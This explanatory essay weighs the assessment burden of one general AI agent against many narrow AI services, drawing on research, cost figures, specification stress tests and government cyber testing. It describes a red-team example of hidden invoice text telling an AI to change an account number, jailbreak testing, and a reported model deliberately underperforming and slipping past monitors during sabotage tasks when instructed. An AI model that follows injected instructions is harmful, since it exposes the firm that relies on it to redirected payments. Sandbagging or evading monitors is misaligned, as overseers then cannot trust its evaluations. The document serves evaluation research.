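# Assessing One General AI Agent or Many Narrow AI Services: The Burden of Evaluation, Red-Teaming and Monitoring

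## What is being compared and what counts as burden

Companies and public bodies can buy artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad forms. A general agent is a single AI system that plans and acts on tasks of almost any kind, including kinds its developer did not list. A set of narrow services consists of separate AI systems, each offered for one defined job with stated inputs, outputs and limits. Whoever relies on either form has to check that it is safe enough before using it and keep checking afterwards. AI safety researchers disagree about which form makes that work harder.

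A building firm with thirty office staff pays invoices, signs contracts with suppliers, schedules site visits and maintains the code behind its website. It could hand all four jobs to one general agent with access to its email, bank portal, calendar and code, or it could buy four narrow services. The first reads an invoice and returns the payee, account number, amount and due date; the second marks unusual clauses in a contract; the third proposes times for a visit; the fourth suggests corrections to code. The two options may give similar results on an ordinary day, but the firm would have to check them in quite different ways.

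Checking starts from a specification, a written statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to test against. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, separates this step of defining a system's purpose from verification, the later step of assessing whether the system works as specified. The firm could write a specification for the invoice service on a single page: return these four fields, flag any that are illegible, and never start a payment. A single page would not be enough for the general agent, because the firm does not know what its staff will ask for. Their requests could range from reconciling the petty cash to writing a dismissal letter.

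A system's task space is the set of all tasks that people may ask it to do. The invoice service has a small task space, though it includes difficult cases such as invoices in Polish, invoices photographed at an angle and forged invoices. Nobody can specify the limits of the agent's task space. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "open-ended domains" where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system.

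Evaluation means measuring what a system can do and how it behaves, usually before release. For the invoice service, the bookkeeper can feed in five hundred old invoices and count the fields it gets wrong. The agent's errors are harder to count. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), evaluating a model means checking whether its output is correct, while evaluating an agent means checking whether it behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints. If a manager tells the agent to sort out a supplier's account, it might read twelve emails, change a spreadsheet and send a reply. The reply may be faultless even if the spreadsheet is wrong, so the tester has to check the whole sequence.

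In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for a system's failures. A red-teamer might hide a line of white text in the footer of an invoice, telling any AI system that reads it to replace the account number. Monitoring means watching a system in use to catch failures and trigger a response, for instance by holding every payment to an account the firm has never paid before.

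An out-of-scope request falls outside a narrow service's job, as when a clerk types a question about employment law into the contract tool. Carry-over is the degree to which a test result on one task is evidence about behaviour on another, such as whether an agent's success with invoices is evidence of how it will handle contracts. A firm with a general agent has to consider carry-over because it will never test every task, while a firm with four separate services can test each on its own job.

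### Purpose-built services, wrapped services and one general agent

Comparing "one agent" with "many services" hides a large difference among the services. A vendor can build the invoice service in two ways, which may look the same to the clerk who uses it. A purpose-built service uses a model trained on labelled invoices for that job alone, which turns an image into four fields and can do little else. A wrapped service uses a base model, which is a trained general model on which developers build one or more products, and puts instructions and software limits around it.

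The arguments for narrow AI services mostly describe purpose-built systems. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why such systems are comparatively easy to evaluate. The developer starts with examples whose right answers are known, keeps some of them out of training, and compares the model's outputs with those answers. The evaluation therefore has an obvious target, can cover the inputs the system will meet, and can be reproduced by a second evaluator with the same data. In their account, evaluation loses all three properties when a model has no set task. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on examples of one job) does not restore them, and the paper still treats a general model fine-tuned for a prediction task as a general model.

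Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of AI in policing, turn this into a rule that the distinction between narrow and general AI "must follow the model, not the wrapper". They would have the police treat a whole chain of software as general-purpose AI if a general model performs even one step, such as pulling names and dates out of free text for a later program.

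The rule is a sound warning to buyers, but it seems too strong as a measure of how much there is to assess. Suppose the software around the invoice service accepts only scanned invoices and passes on only four fields in a fixed format. The base model may be able to write slanted character sketches, but none will reach anyone through those fields, so the assessor can concentrate on wrong amounts and wrong accounts. A wrapper that only instructs the model to keep to invoices gives far less assurance. The label "narrow" is therefore of little use to assessors until they know what the software enforces.

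According to Wang and colleagues, many harms appear only when a model is combined with its application. Tests of the model alone will miss these harms, which is a reason to examine the wrapper too. If a firm builds four wrapped services on one base model, the firm, or somebody on its behalf, therefore has to assess the shared model and four different uses of it.

The general agent may run on the same base model. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes generalist agents as a shared core with modular tools and memory, applied to coding, web browsing, data analysis and office workflows. Such an agent differs from four wrapped services in the range of requests it accepts and the range of actions it can take in response.

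Cost pushes vendors towards wrapping a general model instead of building a narrow one. A purpose-built tool needs labelled data and specialist engineers, whereas the marginal cost of a new application on a general model is the cost of writing a prompt, as Relins and Birks put it. Anyone who recommends narrow services because they are easy to test should therefore say whether the services on offer are purpose-built or wrapped.

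### The four parts of the burden

Assessment burden is the labour, time, money and access needed to reach a stated level of confidence that a system is safe enough. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, ask how much evaluation European regulators may fairly demand. They count the resources needed to develop an evaluation, the resources needed to run it, and its intrusiveness, meaning how far it interferes with the provider's business, infrastructure or users. They consider one evaluation of one model at a time. Comparing whole arrangements over years of use requires a slightly different division into finding out what to test, running the tests, repeating them after changes, and monitoring the system in use.

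Working out what to test takes skill, and firms can easily forget to budget for it. A bookkeeper can list from memory most of the ways that invoice processing goes wrong. For a general agent, the firm would have to list the possible failures in jobs that nobody has yet thought of giving it. Relins and Birks note that developing a purpose-built tool involves much of this work, because the developer has to define the task precisely enough to measure, inspect the training data and study the errors. A buyer of a general model can skip those steps and still have something that appears to work.

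Running a set of tests can cost less than a dollar or more than $2,000. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), testing one chat agent on 108 scenarios with simulated users and an automated judge took about twelve minutes and cost $0.17. That figure covers only the calls to the models that play the users and judge the results, not the wages of whoever wrote the scenarios, which belong under the first part of the burden. Two human evaluators, at fifteen minutes a scenario and $20 an hour, would have cost $1,080. Agents that work through long tasks cost more to test, because every step calls a model at least once and a task can take dozens of steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives figures from a public leaderboard of software agents. One pass over SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and one pass over a related set that includes images costs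 more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three leading models.

Evaluations have to be repeated as a system changes. A development cycle can involve dozens of test runs, as *EarlyEval* notes, and changes continue after release. Relins and Birks observe that a careful study of bias in a general model describes one version of it, that later training may shift the patterns of bias unpredictably, and that there is no established basis for deciding how often to repeat the study. Test sets also become less reliable over time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research on agents, warns that agents and training methods can overfit to familiar tests, and recommends using hidden test sets and periodically replacing test material.

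How much retesting a model update requires depends partly on whether the services share a base model. When the vendor of a purpose-built invoice reader retrains it, the firm retests only invoice reading. When the base model under four wrapped services is replaced, all four need retesting in the same week, much as the general agent would. Four purpose-built services avoid this simultaneous retesting, but they may come from four vendors with different release schedules.

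Watching a system in use costs money for as long as it runs. Bengio and colleagues distinguish inspecting running systems for faults from post-deployment monitoring, a broader activity in which developers and governments track effects, gather complaints and make improvements. Either can be simple for a bounded job. For example, a short program can compare each invoice amount with the purchase order. But deciding whether an agent was right to telephone a supplier's competitor takes judgement, and whoever decides needs the record of what the agent did and what it had been told.

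### Comparing at equal confidence

A quick assessment that supports only a weak claim does not show that the burden is light. The building firm could try its general agent on twenty requests in an afternoon, and spend an afternoon on each of the four services. It would then know that the agent had handled twenty requests properly, but not whether it could leave the agent alone with the bank portal, which is what it wanted to know. The firm therefore could not conclude that the agent took a quarter as much work to assess.

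Mougan and colleagues build this point into their method by comparing burdens at a given level of effectiveness, meaning how much an evaluation reveals about the risk in question. They call an evaluation necessary only if no other is at least as effective and less burdensome. Their worked example concerns AI models that might find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. One test method, HonestCyberEval, is cheap and shows the model the segments of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but a pass is much weaker evidence, because real attackers aren't shown where the flaws are. Another method, CyberGym, tests more flaws of more kinds under realistic conditions and supports firmer conclusions, but it appears to be the most expensive of the three methods they consider. They suggest that evaluators start with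 the cheap method and move to more expensive ones until they are confident enough.

For the office, this means first fixing the claim, for example that the system will send no money to a wrong account in a year of normal use. A developer can support such a claim with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Once the claim is fixed, it makes sense to ask how much work it would take to show that each arrangement meets it. For some claims, no practical amount of testing may be enough.

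The comparison must also cover the same work. Comparing one invoice reader with a general agent would be unfair. It is fair to compare four services with an agent that the firm limits to the same four jobs, or to compare an agent used for everything with as many services as it would take to do the same work.

Equal confidence is hard to establish. Mougan and colleagues concede that no single number captures how informative an evaluation is, so somebody must judge whether two evaluations are equally good. The $0.17 and $1,080 chat-agent runs go through the same scenarios, but they may not provide the same assurance. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cautions that a plausible explanation can mislead an automated judge even when the agent's action was unsafe.

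### Drexler's proposal

The choice between one agent and many services entered the AI safety literature largely through *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Eric Drexler was responding to writers who pictured advanced AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the form of a single agent that could improve itself and pursue goals in the world. He instead proposed comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each perform tasks for a client and together cover every task people want done. In a 2018 talk with the same title, he described such tasks as ones done "in bounded time with bounded resources". High-level services call on narrower ones, and some only coordinate others. When a new need arises, development services design, build and test a new service to meet it, so the collection as a whole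 is general even if no single service is. His favourite example is a translation system, which might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives but only turns text in one language into text in another. The scheme also includes agents, such as self-driving cars, as products with limited goals.

Drexler worried mainly about the self-modifying agent. He treated ease of testing as one of several advantages of services, and he left open whether services working together might start to behave like an agent nobody had designed. The market has since moved far from his translation example. He expected optimisation for the task to keep the system's knowledge directed at translation, whereas a wrapped service relies on instructions and software limits for this.

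There are two competing views of how generality affects the burden of assessment. One is that a general agent's safety is intractable to assess, because nobody can specify an open-ended range of tasks or test enough of them to vouch for the agent's behavior on requests that nobody listed in advance. The other is that generality concentrates the work, because thorough scrutiny of one system can replace thousands of separate assessments, many of which nobody would do well.

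## The case that an open-ended task space cannot be properly assessed

Anyone who tests a system needs to know what a correct result would look like and have some reason to think that the test cases resemble those the system will face in use. People who think general agents are intractable to assess argue that testers of these agents have neither. Drexler added that if an agent has goals of its own, even a good test result may be hard to interpret.

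### Testing parts separately

Drexler starts from ordinary engineering, where a developer who builds a large system from parts with distinct functions can test each part and then the assembly. The developer can also reuse a part that has proved stable. If a vision module worked in one machine, its test record carries over to the next. The self-modifying agent Drexler argued against has no such parts, because its abilities and the process that develops them are contained in one opaque system.

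Drexler's more distinctive claim is that a test result is harder to interpret when the ability being tested belongs to an agent with goals. Suppose a developer wants a component that predicts whether people would approve of a proposed action. The developer can test it alone by comparing its predictions with what people say. If the same ability is part of an agent that pursues goals in the world, the agent's prediction that people would approve of its plan may be accurate, or it may be the answer that lets the plan go ahead. Because of what Drexler calls "potential incentives for deception", a good score has two possible explanations. A good score is similarly ambiguous when a model can distinguish a test from real use.

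Services can also check one another. Engineers routinely compare rival proposals, send designs out for independent review and set a team of attackers against a team of defenders. These methods require checkers that do not share the designer's mistakes or interests. Drexler expects a varied population of task-focused services to supply them. Several highly capable agents might not. Some theorists argue that shared knowledge and objectives would make such agents effectively equivalent, in which case a second agent's review would repeat the first agent's conclusions.

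How far this applies to products now on sale depends on how they are built. If the building firm's contract tool and the tool that checks its output both wrap the same base model, they may overlook the same clause. Drexler claims only that services mitigate the problem of controlling powerful agents. He sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, though he thinks developers could avoid unexpected behaviour among well-tested components more easily than they could confine a self-modifying agent.

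He denies that the testability of his services comes from an exact written statement of what each must do. In his translation example, the developers supply pairs of sentences, a measure to optimise and a budget of computing power, but nobody formally states what it is to translate a language. A service can therefore be narrow without having a specification precise enough to test against.

### When nobody has defined a correct answer

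Relins and Birks hold that building a narrow tool forces its developers to decide what counts as correct. If the tool estimates whether a person will reoffend, for example, they must define reoffending before they can train the model on past cases. They can then calculate an error rate, whether or not they were thinking about safety. They can also break the errors down by ethnicity or age, so that bias shows up as a difference between groups, and vary the inputs to find out which ones changed a score. Because the output is a single score, a police force can say where the tool's contribution ends and the officer's responsibility begins.

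Narrow tools could still be unsafe, and Relins and Birks acknowledge their poor record in criminal justice. But outsiders could measure their faults. The tools were also hard to build, so there were few enough for auditors to keep up with.

If the force asks a general model to summarise an intelligence file, two good summaries may have hardly a sentence in common, and a bad one may contain only true statements but omit the fact that mattered. Without an agreed standard of correctness, the force cannot calculate an error rate. Relins and Birks add that even a mechanical check may not be enough. They cite Rein's 2025 study of models writing program code, in which code that passed its automatic tests was often still unfit for use.

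The other three measurements depend on the first or have problems of their own. Without an error rate, evaluators cannot compare results between groups, and bias can appear in the wording, as when a model describes one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". In 2025, Bai and colleagues, whom Relins and Birks cite, found that models that passed standard tests for explicit bias still associated race with criminality when tested indirectly. A general model will explain any answer on request, but research since 2023 has found that these explanations often do not reflect what determined the answer. Responsibility becomes harder to assign because the officer is reading persuasive prose instead of a score. In experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made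 them less accurate.

Police forces usually reply that an officer will check the output. This can work for a risk score, because the officer knows the tool's error rate and can weigh the score against things the tool could not know, without redoing the calculation. But to see that a model's analysis of a forty-page file is wrong, the officer must either know the right analysis already, in which case the force did not need the model, or work it out from the file, which saves no time. Relins and Birks conclude that forces cannot have both the promised savings and meaningful oversight.

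This seems right about omissions but too strong about much else. If a summary gives a page number for each statement, an officer can confirm the statements far faster than anyone could have written them, but only a full reading would reveal that the summary left out an earlier threat. A force could also have officers redo a randomly chosen one in twenty summaries from scratch. That would yield the error rate an assessment needs, though it would not stop someone from acting on a bad summary in the meantime.

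A larger difficulty with using this argument against generality is that most of it concerns open-ended output, which a narrow service can also produce. A product that only summarises case files has a small task space but all of the problems above. When someone asks a general agent for the date on a letter, anyone can check the answer. The lack of a single right answer also does not rule out measurement. A sentence has many good translations, yet Google's researchers reported in 2016, in work that Drexler describes, that their system was approaching the quality of average human translators. The building firm would still have these problems if it replaced its agent with a narrow tool that writes contract summaries. It might avoid them with a tool that only marks clauses, provided somebody has marked enough contracts by hand for comparison.

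Relins and Birks recommend that public services prefer a narrow tool wherever the data and skills to build one exist, and record their reasons when they choose otherwise. They also want police to pause operational use of general models until researchers have developed methods and findings for particular policing tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence was sufficient, and could demand a new evaluation whenever a model changed. They call this evidence "a concrete and achievable standard". Although they trace the failures to the technology itself, they therefore treat a general model as possible to assess. In their view, nobody has yet done it for police work, and it will have to be done one task at a time.

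### No test of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that a developer who tests a broad sample of tasks, rather than going task by task, cannot use the overall score to support a claim of general ability. A benchmark is a set of test data with a scoring rule, which many researchers use to compare systems. The paper's title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum of everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a last door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

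The comparison is serious because the contents of well-known benchmarks are nearly as haphazard. GLUE, a test of general language understanding, began with about thirty proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. Its makers filtered these, partly for practical reasons such as licensing, and ended with about nine tasks, all of which involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. ImageNet, a test of object recognition, took 45 percent of its images from the United States and about 1 percent each from China and India. Generalising from a sample requires knowing how it relates to the whole, and nobody can say how GLUE's tasks relate to all uses of language.

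An average score across different tasks can also hide whether a system is accurate enough for any particular one. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80 percent accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. The building firm would have the same problem with an agent that scored 95 percent across its office work, if the 5 percent it got wrong were payments.

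Today's benchmarks are far larger than GLUE, but Raji and colleagues expected this growth and thought that adding tasks would not make a benchmark cover everything. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) makes the same point about language models, and holds that existing benchmarks cannot characterise broad capabilities even in combination. Other researchers have tried to get round the problem by measuring the abilities that underlie many tasks, as in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). If a few abilities do govern performance on most tasks, testers need to sample those abilities rather than the tasks, which makes a general benchmark more feasible than it looks.

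The 2021 paper's argument is narrower than some who cite it suppose. The paper recommends benchmarks for well-defined tasks and, for broader questions, audits, adversarial tests, error analysis, and removing components one at a time to see what each contributes. It objects to what people inferred from scores, and it expects the assessment of general models to continue by other means.

Khlaaf (2023) reaches a similar position from safety engineering in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. The paper borrows from self-driving cars the idea of an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its makers state where it may drive and assess it there. General models come with no such statement. Khlaaf concludes that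 this has made evaluating their risk and safety "intractable", because they have too many possible applications, and therefore too many risks.

The argument relies on engineers' definition of risk as the probability of a hazard combined with its severity. Both depend on the setting. An arithmetic error that is a nuisance in petty cash is serious in payroll. Until somebody specifies the setting, neither probability nor severity can be estimated. Khlaaf draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against requirements written for it and have no procedure for certifying a vehicle in general.

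She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Each assessment describes the field of application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise, the protected groups the use could affect, and the assets at stake. If the building firm restricts its general agent to four jobs, it needs four risk assessments, as it would for four services. The services are easier to assess only in that they cannot take on a fifth job, which the agent would attempt if a clerk asked.

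Stating a system's domain also solves only part of the assessment problem. Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so many of the methods that give engineers confidence in conventional software do not transfer. This applies to a purpose-built invoice reader as much as to a general agent.

### Written specifications for general models

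Developers have begun to publish long documents that state how their general models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes another, the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026. Both companies wrote rules of conduct meant to apply to every task, even though neither could list them all. If such rules are precise enough to test against, part of the case for intractability no longer holds, because a tester would know what counts as a failure on a task that nobody foresaw.

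In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where such documents contradict themselves or give no guidance. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, they had a model write a request that set the two values against each other, and versions that leaned towards each one. In one scenario, a manager about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

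They gave more than 300,000 of these scenarios to twelve models from four companies and scored each response from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each of the two values. They measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and taking the larger figure. Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios. Disagreement between models trained on the same document may mean that the document is unclear.

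Zhang and colleagues checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, using three AI models as judges. All five failed together in 0.7 percent of the scenarios where their responses largely agreed, and in 9.7 percent of those where they disagreed most. When five quite different responses all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault, and a closer reading of examples supported this. Under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid helping with harm, and for some requests about risky research, any response violates one of these principles.

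The judges also had trouble agreeing. Given the same specification and 5,000 responses, one judge found fault with 48 percent and the other two with about 36 percent each. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed, for example, about whether a model may refuse to retell a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis. On a narrower task, such as checking whether a payment went to the right account, a bookkeeper and an auditor would rarely disagree.

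The scenarios were written to provoke conflict, so these rates do not describe ordinary use, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, in a random sample of the scenarios all five OpenAI models passed 76 percent of the time, so the specification gave a usable answer in most of these deliberately hard cases.

In a successor study from October 2026, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues worked instead from system cards, which are developers' reports on how a model behaves and how they tested it. They treated the safety claims in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as specifications, and found 56 claims in three areas, including self-harm and violent content. An outsider could test 29 of them by prompting the model, but an established safety benchmark contained a relevant prompt for only 17 of those 29.

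Both models refused more than 95 percent of the benchmark's harmful requests as written. Moshood and colleagues then tried 1,836 altered versions, and automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model appeared to comply after refusing the original. People reviewed all 312 and confirmed 19, while the other 293 were false alarms. The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims that a failure to refuse could disprove. These claims were specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike a claim of "general ability", but testing them required human review. Most of the 27 claims that outsiders could not test concerned the model's internal workings or evaluations that only the developer could repeat, so the obstacle was mainly lack of access rather than the breadth of the task space.

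Authors can also repair a specification. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure for correcting written rules on classifying conversations. Several models apply the rules to real conversations, and where their answers differ, a program traces the disagreement to a passage and drafts a correction for a person to approve. The models must come from different vendors, because models from one family share biases and may misread a rule in the same way. But classifying conversations is a bounded task, and it is unclear whether this process would ever finish for a document meant to cover every request.

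Anthropic has moved away from detailed rules. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Claude's current constitution puts broad values and good judgement ahead of rigid rules, and includes reasons for its instructions. This may well produce better behaviour in situations nobody foresaw, where a rule would give no guidance or the wrong guidance, but it makes testing harder. The firm can check "never start a payment" against the bank statement, but to check "use good judgement" it needs a judge, and must decide how far to trust that judge.

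### Whether partial testing can be enough

Exhaustive testing is impossible for nearly any useful system. Nobody can test an invoice reader on every possible invoice, for example, yet nobody thinks this makes it impossible to assess. The case against general agents therefore needs the further claim that they cannot be tested enough.

Human professions seem to be evidence against the claim that an open-ended task space cannot be properly assessed. A medical school examines students on a small sample of diseases, and the licence that follows lets them treat conditions they were never examined on. Employers hire office managers for jobs whose tasks no one could list in advance. If a sample of tasks and a period of supervision are enough to assess people, they might be enough to assess an agent.

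One reply is that examiners rely on what they already know about people. A student who can diagnose pneumonia and explain the reasoning almost certainly knows not to prescribe bleach, so examiners don't test for that. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues warned in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that methods from human testing transfer poorly to AI, where testers cannot assume any single underlying design. They thought a specialised system need only be reliable within its specified range, but a general one must also keep its values steady as it adapts to new situations. They called the search for a standard set of tests for this "futile". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West reject average human performance as a yardstick for safety-critical AI, arguing that AI failures are hard to predict and unlike human ones.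 Relins and Birks add that a colleague's reasoning is at least some guide to the quality of the conclusion, whereas a model's fluency is not.

These replies weaken the analogy but do not refute it. Testers can give an agent ten thousand exams, reset its memory between them, and try to trick it in every one, which no examiner could do with a student. They have less background knowledge about the agent than an examiner has about a student, but they can gather far more evidence. Whether that evidence makes up for the missing knowledge depends on how well results on one task predict results on the next. Professional licences are also less open-ended than they seem. A doctor's licence does not cover flying an aircraft, and a pilot needs further approval to fly a different type. Licensing bodies do roughly what Khlaaf recommends, although the domains they use are wide.

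How much testing is enough also depends on how much failure people will accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* describes the reliability levels that engineers use for protective functions in hazardous plants. The lowest level allows a function to fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and the highest allows at most 0.01 percent. An agent that drafts letters for a manager to read could be worth having even if it failed more often than the lowest level allows, but one that pays suppliers unattended would have to meet at least that level.

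The firm can therefore reduce the problem by limiting what the agent may do, while leaving its staff free to ask for anything. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns robots and other machines that use general models, argues that safe deployment does not require fully verifying an unrestricted model. Trust can come instead from limits on how the model's output affects the world and from evidence that others can check independently. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes how robotics engineers apply limits like these. They let a capable but unproven controller run only while a monitor confirms that the robot is in a region where safety can be enforced. Otherwise, a simpler, verified controller takes over. The paper notes that systems built on general models typically lack such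 "certified operating regions".

For the building firm, such a limit might be a rule in the bank's software that blocks any payment a manager hasn't approved. The firm could test that rule thoroughly without knowing what anyone will ask the agent to do. No comparable rule would catch a mistake about notice periods in a dismissal letter, because the harm comes from what the letter says, and someone who knows employment law would have to read it.

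## The case that one general system gathers the work in one place

Some facts about a general agent do not depend on the job it is doing. If the building firm's agent obeys instructions hidden in invoices, it may also obey those hidden in contracts and emails. If its base model can break into a well-defended computer network, it has that ability even when its job is scheduling site visits. An evaluator can investigate such facts once, for the base model, more thoroughly than any buyer of an invoice reader could afford to, and everyone who builds on the model can use the results.

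### Sharing the cost of one deep assessment

Suppose a thorough assessment of a base model costs *F*, checking each use of the assessed model costs *u*, and assessing a separate service from scratch, to the same level of confidence, costs *s*. For *n* uses, assessment costs *F* + *nu* with a shared model and *ns* with separate services. If *s* is larger than *u*, the shared model is cheaper to assess once *n* exceeds *F*/(*s* − *u*). With invented figures of $2 million for the model, $5,000 for each use and $25,000 for each separate service, the shared model is cheaper beyond 100 uses.

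The case depends on *s* − *u*, the work that the shared assessment saves on each use. It saves work only to the extent that the model's test results apply to that use. For the building firm's invoice reader, it may save nothing. The bookkeeper can learn most of what the firm wants to know about a purpose-built reader by testing it on five hundred old invoices. Such a reader cannot hack or scheme, so a deep study of those dangers would find nothing.

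The saving also comes from sharing a base model, which a firm can do without using a general agent. Four wrapped services on one base model share *F* just as the four jobs of a single agent do. The argument is therefore much stronger against many separately trained models than against several wrapped services. The agent saves further work only because the firm has one set of permissions and one record of activity to inspect instead of four.

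Expertise is harder to expand than budgets. Thirty specialists in AI deception could assign ten people to each of three base models, but if they had to cover three thousand separately trained services, each service would get about two working days a year from one specialist. Most of those services would need less than that, but someone would have to examine them all to be sure which ones needed more.

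Separate vendors can avoid some of the duplicated work by pooling their tests. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists risk evaluations among the areas where rival developers might benefit from cooperating, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. For example, a hundred makers of invoice readers could share one collection of forged invoices, though each would still have to run the tests and fix its own model.

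### The testing behind one release

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the system card for GPT-6 Astra, illustrates how much testing a large developer can do on one model. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also had its own testers, outsiders and automated attackers search for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. It retested jailbreaks found in earlier rounds to check that the fixes still worked.

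Irregular, an outside security firm, tested the same model's hacking ability with three sets of challenges. In the set built on real systems, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

One repair to the base model can improve many products. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in its hacking jailbreak set, against 59 percent for Sol, and credits new training techniques. Because the improvement is in the model, every product that moves to Astra gets it. These products can vary widely, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the next generation of models for office work, for coding and for other companies to build on. If a hundred vendors had each trained their own model, each would have had to find and repair the weakness. However, customers who stay on the old model do not get the repair, and those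 who switch have to retest their own uses.

Monitoring has a similar economy of scale. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". A vendor with forty customers could hardly pay for that, and it would see only the problems that arise among those forty. A provider that monitors thousands of businesses can recognise an attack on one of them from an earlier attack on another.

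One OpenAI finding should worry anyone who plans to rely on a single assessment. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. It was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI had pushed the model to behave this way, and in the company's other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But if a future model did this without being told to, it would mislead everyone who relied on the shared assessment.

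### A test that no invoice company would commission

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what attackers could do with leading models. Its hardest test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

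AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The median cost of model usage per run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the median price, twelve runs of the newer model cost about $2,000, far less than five months of specialists' time. Nearly all the expense was in building the test, and AISI expects to use its tests on other developers' models too.

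AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so the results measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. The company that sells the building firm its contract tool would never commission such a test. It has no use for a mock corporate network, and it probably could not obtain a version of the model without safeguards. But if its tool runs on GPT-6.2 Astra and has access to the firm's systems, the results matter to the firm because they indicate how much damage could follow if an attacker got past the wrapper.

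Such an investment can lose its value quickly. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. By December two models had solved Zero Energy the first time the institute tried them on it, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the test to last much longer. A test that the leading models always pass can no longer rank them, so somebody has to build a harder one. The fixed cost in the formula above therefore recurs, perhaps every few months.

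### Outside experts inside the developer

An outsider who has only the finished model cannot answer some questions about its risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model may do serious harm inside the company developing it, well before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Apollo, which studies whether models try to undermine human control, concludes that evaluators need the same access as an employee.

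A few developers can give a few evaluators that kind of access, but it is hard to imagine thousands of vendors doing so. Sellers of wrapped services could not offer it, because they do not know how the base model was trained.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It gave six METR staff equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

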